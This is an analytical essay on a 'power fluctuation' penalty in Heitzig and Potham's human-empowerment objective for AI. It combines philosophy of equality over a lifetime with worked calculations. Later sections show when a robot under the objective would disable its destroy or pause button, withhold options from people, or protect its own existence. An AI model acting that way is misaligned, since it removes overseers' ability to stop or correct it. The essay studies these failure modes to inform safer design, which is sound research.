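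By this argument, a path between 1 and 3 bits is exactly as good as a steady 2 if bits measure how much good power does for a person, but they may not. Going from 2 options to 4 might improve someone's life more than going from 4 to 8, even though each step adds one bit. The steady person would then be better off in total, and Sidgwick could agree. A designer could defend a curved scale as an estimate of how much each further bit helps. This estimate would give steadiness no value of its own, and evidence about people's lives could show that the estimate is wrong.

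### Inequality at a particular time

McKerlie, in *Equality and Time* (1989), challenges the view that only whole lives matter. Davies (2018), in *Health(care) and the Temporal Subject*, retells one of his examples. On a city block, young people live well while old people are isolated and neglected in cramped, substandard retirement homes. The old people lived well when they were young, and today's young people will end up in the same homes. Their whole lives are equally good, but McKerlie considers the block unjust. In another of his examples, one group dominates and exploits another, and later the two groups change places. Davies comments that people who take turns dominating each other don't relate to each other as equals.

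One answer to these examples is McKerlie's "simultaneous segments view", which adds up the inequality between people at each time and gives no weight to unevenness within a life. If everyone on the block were the same age, they would all live well and later all live badly. Each life would be as uneven as before, but there would be no inequality at any time. Similarly, if two people's power moves between 1 and 2 bits, the view counts inequality when they trade places but not when they rise together. Heitzig and Potham's formula ranks these cases in the opposite order when η is above 1, so McKerlie's examples support aversion to inequality between people but not a large η.

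Other philosophers explain the examples differently. Galanis and Veneziani, in *Equality of when?*, favour comparing corresponding stages of people's lives, such as one person's old age with another's. The city block is fair by that standard, because everyone has the same kind of old age. Juliana Bidadanure, whose work Davies discusses, thinks the block is troubling because segregation and poverty lead to disrespect, which is a problem of how people treat each other. Kappel, in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, suggests that anyone who takes such examples seriously should give priority to the badly off rather than revise the ideal of equality.

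Davies offers a case that depends less on disrespect. He measures health in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in perfect health counts as 1 and a year in poor health counts as less:

| | First 40 years | Next 40 years | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adali | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Bilal | 40 | 4 | 44 |

Suppose both are now 40 and doctors can treat only one of them. Adali's life as a whole will be worse, so a view based only on whole lives gives no reason to prefer Bilal. Davies thinks Bilal has at least some claim, because he is about to spend 40 years in extremely poor health. His claim is modest and hard to deny, but it depends on how bad his condition will be and not on evenness, since it would be just as strong if he had been in poor health all along.

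### Priority to the worse times of a life

According to the "priority view", which Derek Parfit set out in a 1991 lecture, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. If the view also applies to different periods of a single life, the same help matters more in a bad period than in a good one, so an objective should favour an even life.

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) reject this kind of priority when only one person is involved. They imagine someone who has an even chance of developing a slight impairment, which limits how far she can walk, or a very severe one, which leaves her unable to sit up for much of the time. Before anyone knows which it will be, she can have one of two treatments. One would cure the slight impairment, and the other would reduce the very severe impairment to a severe one. She finds the treatments equally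 good. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a stranger who decides for her may reasonably be indifferent too. According to the priority view, the stranger must choose the treatment for the very severe impairment, in some cases even if the person herself prefers the other one.

Otsuka and Voorhoeve judge a group differently from a single person. If half the group will develop one impairment and half the other, they agree that treatment for the very severe one should come first, because helping people with the lesser impairment would mean not helping others who are worse off. When only one person is involved, nobody else has a competing claim.

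Porter (*In Defence of the Priority View*, 2012) doesn't share Otsuka and Voorhoeve's intuition about the single person. He finds it natural to save her from a life spent mostly in bed, even against her slight preference, because severe symptoms are worse to have. He points out that they cite no survey evidence that others share their judgment of this case, although they cite some for the group case. Parfit (*Another Defence of the Priority View*, 2012) also answers their objections. In a later paper, Otsuka objects that the priority view ignores "prudential justifications", which justify a choice to someone on the grounds that it is in their own expected interest.

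The dispute is about risk, so it bears most directly on whether an objective should be more risk-averse than the people it is meant to benefit, and only indirectly on fluctuation over time. The standard priority view, as Otsuka notes, gives weight to how well a person's whole life goes, so it is neutral between an even and an uneven life with the same total. Only a version like McKerlie's, which gives priority to whoever is badly off at a particular time, favours the even life.

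Heitzig and Potham's formula has a similar effect on power. If a person alternates between 1 and 3 bits and η is 1, adding 0.1 bits to each low period raises the objective more than adding 0.3 bits to each high one. Someone who wants the larger gain could complain that overruling them benefits nobody else. If the low and high levels belonged to two people, the weaker person's claim would be a reply to this complaint. Within one life, there is a reply only if a person's interests at a bad time count separately from their interests over their life as a whole.

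### The order of good and bad times

Velleman, in *Well-Being and Time* (1991), argues that people have these two kinds of interest. He compares a life that begins in deprivation and ends in success with one that begins happily and ends in misery. Even if the good and bad moments balance exactly, most people would consider the rising life better. He uses Michael Slote's example of two politicians, one who gains high office after years of failure and one who gains the same office young and then loses it for good.

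Slote explains this by arguing that good things matter more when they come late in life. Velleman doubts this. If a politician had to choose between ten successful years in his thirties and ten in his fifties, and knew nothing else about his life, he would probably be indifferent. Velleman thinks the connections between events matter instead. An election victory gives meaning to the years of effort before it, whereas a lottery win that brings the same happiness makes those years look wasted.

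If Velleman is right, no formula based only on levels of power can measure how well a life goes. Heitzig and Potham's objective may even rank some lives the wrong way round, because its discounting places 3 bits of power followed by 1 above 1 bit followed by 3. A steady life is not Velleman's ideal either, since the life he calls better is very uneven.

Hersch and Weltman, in *A new well-being atomism* (2022), defend the opposite view, that the value of a life depends only on the value of each of its moments. In the usual form of this view, as they describe it, the order of the moments makes no difference. If the value of a life is the sum of the value of its moments, an even life is no better than an uneven one with the same total. Dorsey, in *The Significance of a Life's Shape* (2015), also finds it plausible that rising lives are better, and asks what best explains this. None of these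 views holds that evenness is valuable in itself.

Velleman's account of single moments better supports a concern about low periods. He argues that a happy adulthood can compensate for an unhappy youth but can't make the youth itself better. People live in each moment as well as through a whole life, so what is good for them at one moment is a real interest that the good of the whole life doesn't automatically override. This is a reason to care about low periods even if high ones follow.

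### Why lost power is hard to repay

Davies suggests that the right period to consider depends on the good in question. Few people object when the young have less wealth than the old, as long as each generation has its turn at both. Severe pain is different because people want it to stop now, and later comfort often can't make up for it.

Power is like wealth when a person has plenty of it. Someone who has 8 options this year and 32 next year has little to complain about. At very low levels, power is more like pain. A person with hardly any power also can't consent, refuse or object, which is less true of someone who is poor or in pain. Others can sell her house or place her children with another family, and these decisions may stand after she recovers her power.

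She also can't protect her later interests. The compensation argument assumes that the later gain will come, but people often have to insist on what others owe them, and a powerless person can't. Wolff and de-Shalit found that poor people often describe complete dependence as worse than extreme poverty. A social worker told them that dependent people are worst off when they don't even know how to complain to the authorities.

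These points apply to deep falls in power. If a person goes from 8 options to 4 but can still refuse, object and leave, they can defend themselves as well as before.

### A floor or a smooth path

Concern about deep falls in power supports a floor below which nobody's power should drop at any time. Davies defends a floor for health, a view he calls "momentary sufficientarianism". On this view, people have much stronger claims to healthcare when their health falls below the threshold, even for a moment. He treats a shortfall as an injustice only if others could have avoided it, and he doesn't think every past shortfall entitles a person to compensation. Axel Gosseries, whom Davies discusses, proposes a similar view, based on dignity, that doesn't require people to be able to meet their basic needs every second.

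To compare a floor with a penalty on fluctuation, one can calculate how far power is below the floor on average. The loss from fluctuation in the table is the amount by which the steady equivalent is below the average, for η = 1 and no discounting:

| Path in bits | Loss from fluctuation | Average shortfall, floor at 1 bit | Average shortfall, floor at 1.5 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.25 |
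| 3, 5 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The first three paths incur the same penalty, although only the third takes the person down to 0 bits, where they can't influence anything. With a floor at 1 bit, the path between 1 and 3 bits is acceptable. The last path is steady, so it incurs no fluctuation penalty, but it is always below both floors.

The curved scale as a whole is better than this comparison suggests, because it gives low moments the most weight and would rank the last path far below a steady 2 bits. Unlike a strict floor, however, it allows trade-offs. With η = 1, one moment at 0 bits and six at 3 bits rank equal to seven moments at 2 bits. If each moment lasts a year, the objective would allow a person to have no influence over their life for a year in return for six better years. A strict floor at 1 bit rules this out, however large the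 later gain.

The most obvious difficulty with a floor is choosing its level. Following Liam Shields, Davies looks for needs that people can satisfy completely. Pain relief is an example, because once the pain has gone, more medicine adds nothing. The number of a person's options has no such point, but some abilities do. A person either can or can't refuse medical treatment, leave an employer or bring a complaint before a court. A floor for power would therefore be easier to justify as a list of such abilities than as a number of bits. Someone who can choose between four flavours of ice cream has 2 bits of power but may still be unable to refuse anything important.

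A strict floor would also forbid some temporary losses of power that people have good reason to accept. For example, a patient under general anaesthetic can't object for several hours, but she agreed to this beforehand, others have a duty to protect her, and she will soon wake up. A sensible floor would permit a temporary loss under these conditions.

### People who prefer an uneven life

Many people choose periods with little freedom, but this doesn't always reduce their power. Wolff and de-Shalit discuss Sen's example of a rich person who fasts and eats as little as someone who is starving, but could have a meal at any time. Choosing less freedom reduces people's power only when they can't immediately undo the choice, as when a sailor's ship leaves port.

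Suppose the sailor would have 1 bit of power at sea and, thanks to his pay, 3 bits for an equally long time afterwards, but 2 bits throughout if he stayed ashore. With η = 1, the voyage is equivalent to a steady 1.68 bits, so the objective favours staying ashore. Heitzig and Potham's system has no beliefs about what he actually wants, so it makes no difference that he has dreamed of the voyage for years.

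Whether acting on this ranking is paternalistic depends on how the system does it. Pettit points out that an offer people can reject adds an option, while one they can't reject reduces their freedom just as a penalty would, even if they welcome it. A system that finds the sailor steady work ashore leaves him free to go to sea. If it has his application turned down for his own good, it overrides his judgment about his own life, which is what people usually mean by paternalism. It also becomes the kind of doorkeeper Pettit describes, so the sailor's power becomes steadier but less secure.

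Some paternalism may be justified. Otsuka holds that a person's own interest can justify diverting part of their money into their own pension fund, even if the policy is paternalistic. Smoothing a person's power is harder to justify in this way, because forced saving aims to make people better off over their lives as a whole, whereas a penalty on fluctuation can favour a path with less power on average.

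The sailor can change his plans when he returns, but some choices can't be undone later. The philosopher Norman Daniels asks how people would divide healthcare between the stages of life if they didn't know their own age and had to live through every stage. Davies replies that some would accept great hardship in old age simply because they care more about their youth. By 80, they might regret the choice and be unable to reverse it. A floor would protect them at that age and still let the sailor go to sea, provided he can refuse a dangerous order and leave the ship when his contract ends.

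## What would an AI system do under such a penalty?

No published experiment has varied the strength of the penalty on fluctuation. Predictions about its effects come from working through the formulas in small cases.

### What the experiments tested

In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 simulation, a robot in a small gridworld, a floor plan made of square cells, fetched a key and unlocked a door for a person. The objective counted every open cell as a possible goal, and η was 1.1.

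During training, the program first learned how the person would walk towards each possible goal. The robot then learned by trial and error which of its actions led to high long-term power, using tabular Q-learning, which stores an estimate for every combination of state and action in a table. The five successful runs differed only in their random seeds.

The experiment doesn't test the penalty, partly because η was the same in every run. The task also offers no choice between steady and fluctuating power. Once the door is open, the person has more power at every later moment, so any objective that rises with power favours opening the door, including a plain average of bits and even a formula that rewards fluctuation.

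A suitable test would make the robot choose between keeping 7 cells open to the person at all times and alternating between 4 cells and 16. Keeping 7 cells open gives 2.81 bits, while the alternation has a steady equivalent of 2.97 bits at η = 0.1 and 2.68 bits at η = 1. The robot should therefore alternate at the lower η and keep the 7 cells open at the higher one. Each period of the alternation would have to be long, because the measure of power already counts cells that the person can reach after a short wait.

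Heitzig and Potham (2026) announced a companion paper on estimating power in larger environments and testing the approach empirically, but it does not appear to have come out by early December 2026. The closest follow-up, *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026), compares individual power with empowerment and with how much an observer could learn about a person's goal from what happens. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, the latter two, both information-based measures, picked the same best state 58% of the time. Each simulated episode lasted a single step, so power could not fluctuate.

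Experiments with other objectives can't establish what an AI system would do under this penalty. Yang and colleagues found that how often an assistant disempowered a bystander varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even on identical layouts. An assistant's behaviour under an objective that adds up power over time may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour under one that penalizes fluctuation.

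### Investing in later power

When a system expects people's power to rise, a higher η makes it give less weight to later gains. Suppose a person has 1 bit of power now and will have 3 bits later. With η = 1, a small gain now counts 4 times as much as the same gain later, and with η = 2 it counts 16 times as much.

Discounting widens the gap. With a discount factor of 0.99, a rise from 1 bit to 3 that is certain to happen takes at least 69 steps on Heitzig and Potham's measure. If the system discounts later moments at the same rate, a moment 69 steps away has half the weight of the present one, and the ratios become 8 and 32.

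The effect is stronger for larger sacrifices. Suppose the person could give up half a bit for one moment, falling from 1 bit to 0.5, and in return have 4 bits instead of 3 at some later moments. Without discounting, the exchange is worthwhile if the higher level lasts for at least this many moments:

| η | Later moments needed |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 22 |

With η = 2, even an enormous gain in later power would have to last more than 16 moments.

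If a person's power is going to fall, the system saves, giving up some of that power now to add to it later. Suppose the person has 3 bits now and will have 1 bit later. Giving up half a bit now is justified if it adds at least 0.16 bits later when η = 1, or 0.05 bits when η = 2. The system would save heavily for a town whose only mine is about to close, and spend more now in a town that expects a boom.

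Higher returns on saving weaken this tendency only up to a point. Suppose each unit of money adds one bit of power. The system has 4 units to spend on a person who would otherwise have 1 bit now and 3 bits later, and every unit it saves doubles by then. If the system maximized the person's average bits over time, it would save everything, leaving the person with 1 bit now and 11 later. With η = 1, it spends 3 units now and saves 1, so the person has 4 bits now and 5 later.

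In general, if each unit saved grows to R units, the system saves until later power exceeds present power by

log₂(R) / η

bits, provided it has enough to spend. When savings double, the difference is 1 bit for η = 1 and half a bit for η = 2. The amount of money doesn't affect this difference.

The penalty is useful if a system would otherwise keep people's power low now for the sake of abundance far in the future. Its main danger is that the system may wrongly expect people's power to rise, and so use up resources early that they turn out to need later.

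The restraint matters less for near and reliable gains, because the measure counts them in advance. Suppose a trainee has 2 sure options now and will certainly have 8 in 20 steps. With ζ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.99, the trainee already has 2.59 bits of power today, compared with 1 bit without the training. The measure includes most of the gain from the start, so a high η hardly discourages the investment. A high η discourages investment most when the gains are far in the future or go to other people. For example, the options of the next generation don't count towards anyone's power today.

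### When the system would disable its pause button

Pausing an AI system takes away its help for a while, so people's power falls and then recovers. Heitzig and Potham study this in an example with one person, a robot and two buttons. One button pauses and restarts the robot, and the other destroys it. The robot decides whether each button works.

While the robot is active, the person has y bits of power with its help. While it is paused or destroyed, the person has x bits, so pausing it reduces the person's power by d = y − x bits. A working pause button adds one bit, because the person can choose whether the robot runs. A working destroy button adds another. At each step, the robot is paused with probability p, whether or not it was paused before, and the person destroys it with probability q.

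According to Proposition 10 of the 2026 paper, the robot will usually disable the destroy button but leave the pause button working unless p, q or d is too large. The paper's main formula expresses the lack of power as 2^(−ηy), but the proof in the appendix uses power-law terms such as y^(−η). These terms are correct in the 2025 version of the example, which counted power in goals, and may be left over from it. The figures below come from redoing the calculation with the main formula and with ξ, the inequality aversion across people, set to 1.

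If the pause button is disabled, the lack of power at each step is 2^(−ηy). If it works, the lack is 2^(−η(y+1)) while the robot is active and 2^(−η(x+1)) while it is paused. For a robot that starts out active, the discounted average is

(1 − γp)·2^(−η(y+1)) + γp·2^(−η(x+1))

The robot leaves the button working if this average is smaller than 2^(−ηy). Multiplying both sides by 2^(η(y+1)) and rearranging gives

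γp·(2^(ηd) − 1) < 2^η − 1

The left side is the cost of the pauses, and the right side is the benefit of the extra bit. If a pause costs at most one bit, the condition always holds. For larger d, raising η increases the cost faster than the benefit. The table shows the highest p at which the robot would leave the button working, for a discount factor close to 1:

| Power lost during a pause | Plain average of bits | η = 1 | η = 2 |
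|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/5 |
| 3 bits | 1/3 | 1/7 | 1/21 |
| 5 bits | 1/5 | 1/31 | 1/341 |
| 10 bits | 1/10 | 1/1,023 | about 1/350,000 |

Heitzig and Potham give a numerical example with y = 100 and x = 90, and report a limit on p of about 1/11. With the main formula and η = 1, the limit is about 1/1,000. The limits differ because 100 goals are only slightly more than 90, whereas 100 bits represent 1,024 times as many options as 90 bits. The appendix also gives an approximate rule for large x and y, γpd < 1. This is the condition for a plain average of bits, and it doesn't show the effect of the penalty because it doesn't include η.

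The robot tolerates a working destroy button only if people will almost never use it, because destruction is permanent. With d = 2, a discount factor of 0.99 and hardly any pauses, q must be below about 1 in 300 for a plain average of bits, 1 in 1,400 for η = 1 and 1 in 8,300 for η = 2.

The proposition probably overstates how much power a person loses during a short pause. It assigns the person x bits during any pause, but Heitzig and Potham's definition of power includes goals that the person can attain after the robot restarts. With p = 1/3, a pause lasts 1.5 steps on average. If the person's goals can wait, such a pause lowers their power by only about 0.04 bits. They would lose several bits only if the pause were long or if they needed constant help, as when the system runs a ventilator or a power grid.

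### What this means for human oversight

In the example, the robot's help is always beneficial, so a pause never prevents any harm. Real overseers press a pause button because they suspect something is wrong. Under this objective, the more often they expect to press it, the more reason the system has to disable it. The system also relies on its own estimate of d. If it overestimates how much it helps, it also overestimates how bad a pause would be, and it then disables the button when people need it most.

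Including the system's own faults in its model can reverse the effect of η. Suppose a pause lowers the person's power by 2 bits, but some pauses stop a fault that would have left it one bit lower still. With η = 1, the robot would leave the button working at any pause rate if at least 21% of pauses stopped such a fault. With η = 2, 6% would be enough, because a higher η also gives more weight to the very low levels of power that faults would cause. A strong preference for steady power is therefore compatible with human oversight if the system models its own errors realistically.

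Lowering η also helps, but only up to the limits that apply to a plain average of bits. Engineers could build the pause button so that the system can't disable it. The system would still have an incentive to avoid being paused, so a capable one might discourage people from pressing the button.

Another remedy is to leave pauses out of the penalty, for example by counting people's power during a pause at its level just before the pause. The button would then only add to the objective. But if the system expected people's power to fall for some other reason, it could raise its score by provoking a pause shortly beforehand, which would keep the count at the higher level.

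Heitzig and Potham's alternative is to use the long-term score only as a limit on what a system may do. The limit rules out any action that makes the future worse than constant power at the present level, which leaves the robot in the button example with no permitted action. A person with a working pause button has y + 1 bits, and any chance of a pause makes the future worse than y + 1 bits forever. Disabling the button is also worse, because it leaves the person with y bits. The designers would therefore have to exempt pauses from the limit.

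### Withholding options that people might misuse

The risk of permanent loss also gives the system a reason to keep dangerous options from people. In a 2025 example, Heitzig and Potham consider a robot that can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. The person can attain 100 goals while awake but only one in a coma. Having the pill adds at most one further goal.

With η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the robot provides the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is below about 1 in a million. The same calculation gives a limit of about 1 in 50 million for η = 2 and about 1 in 46,000 for a plain average of bits.

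Few people would object to a robot that withholds this pill, but cars, ladders and strong medicines can also cause permanent harm. They make many more goals achievable than the pill does, so the system would accept a higher risk of harm from them. But raising η to make people's power steadier also makes the system more protective, whether or not they want that.

### Preparing for the system's own failure

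People who rely on an AI system lose power when it breaks down. A penalty on fluctuation doesn't discourage this reliance if the system's world model assumes the system will always work.

Heitzig and Potham's remedy, in Appendix D of the 2026 paper, is to add failures to the model. At each step, the robot stops acting with probability δ, either temporarily or for good. They suggest a δ greater than 1 − γ. For permanent failures, the share of the objective's weight that falls on the time after the failure is

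γδ / (1 − γ + γδ)

When δ equals 1 − γ, this share is about half. With a discount factor of 0.99, the system would plan as if it were going to fail after 100 steps on average.

Suppose the system can either do everything for a person or teach them to manage alone. If it does everything, the person has 5 bits of power while the system works and 1 bit after it fails. If it teaches them, they have 3 bits in both cases. Without failures in the model, the system does everything, whatever η is. With permanent failures in the model, it teaches if the average time until failure is shorter than the following limits:

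| Objective | Limit in steps | Limit if each step is a week |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of bits | 99 | 2 years |
| η = 1 | 396 | 8 years |
| η = 2 | 1,584 | 30 years |

Here a stronger penalty makes the system prepare people for an unlikely breakdown, as its designers would want. This also helps with oversight. Once people can manage alone, they lose nothing from a pause, so the system has no reason to disable the button.

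The failure rate that designers add to the model is fixed, so the system can't reduce it by protecting itself. It can still reduce other threats to its operation, and Heitzig and Potham list protecting its own existence among its likely behaviours. An exaggerated failure rate can also leave people with less power than they could have had. In the example, a person whose system runs for decades has 3 bits of power throughout instead of 5.

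Appendix D also allows for a small chance at each step that the robot becomes corrupted and works against human power. To represent the corrupted robot's aims, the calculation reverses the sign of total power in corrupted states. It reverses the sign of the long-term score again when the uncorrupted robot evaluates such a state.

This calculation is flawed because the long-term score falls as a path gets longer, and reversing the sign makes it rise instead. With η = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a steady 2 bits gives a total lack of 25 under a sound robot. If corruption left the person's power unchanged, the reversed score would correspond to a lack of 0.0025. The system would therefore rate its own corruption as a great improvement and give almost no weight to what people could do afterwards. Designers could avoid this by reversing the sign of the steady equivalent, which doesn't depend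 on the length of the path, but the reversed curve would still reward fluctuation in the corrupted states.

### Soft maximization and its limits

Heitzig and Potham call their system's random choice among actions soft maximization. They chose it because a system that always took the top-scoring action might push unmeasured aspects of power to extremes. The probability of an action is proportional to 2^(βL), where L is the long-term score that follows the action and β is the degree of maximization. With β = 5, the value used in the gridworld, an action that scores 0.2 higher than another is twice as likely.

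This protects against small errors, but an action whose score is 3 too high becomes 32,768 times as likely. The list of possible goals could cause such an error. If the list contains eight variants of every attainable goal instead of one, measured power rises by 3 bits, even though the person can't do anything new. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that a system could game the choice of this list, and they do not claim that individual power is a safe objective by itself.

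Raising η, like raising ρ, makes the system's choice less random unless designers lower β in proportion. A permanent difference of 0.2 bits in power changes the score by 0.2 × η, so the better action is twice as likely as the worse one with η = 1 and four times as likely with η = 2.

A soft choice also gives harmful actions some probability. With β = 5 and η = 1, an action that causes a permanent loss of 3 bits is 1/32,768 as likely as one that causes no loss. If the system faces such a choice 10,000 times, it has about a 26% chance of taking the harmful action at least once. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham described a robot that opens boxes of switches and hands the useful ones to a person, while a growing share of the switches would destroy the world. With a small β, the robot expects to make mistakes, so it decides sooner that it should stop opening boxes, but it is also more likely to open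 another by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest planning with a small β and acting with a larger one.

The effect of soft maximization also depends on how often the robot can reconsider. Proposition 10 assumes that the robot always takes the best action. Suppose instead that β = 5 and η = 1, a pause loses 2 bits, p is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. If the robot decides only once, it leaves the pause button working with a probability of about 90%. If it can enable or disable the button at every step, each decision affects only a small part of a long future, so the two options have nearly equal scores. The robot then chooses a working button only about 51% of the time. Raising this to 99% would require a β above 800, which would make the robot's larger decisions almost fully maximizing.

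Soft maximization requires a program that computes the scores and draws an action from them. A written instruction to a language model may not have the same effect. In a forum comment, Heitzig describes a bot based on Claude Opus 4.6 that was instructed to increase human power but not to maximize it. The bot still frequently told people that it was trying to maximize human empowerment. This anecdote covers only what the bot said, not how it acted, but it illustrates why Heitzig wants programmers to write the decision rule of any potentially dangerous system themselves.

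In the design he sketches, an algorithm first finds the actions that carry only a small risk of reducing total human power. Other components then score these actions for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and the system makes a soft choice among them. Errors in those scores could lead only to actions that had already passed the power test. But leaving a pause button working would fail the same test if people relied heavily on the system and were likely to pause it, so this design would also need an exception for pauses.
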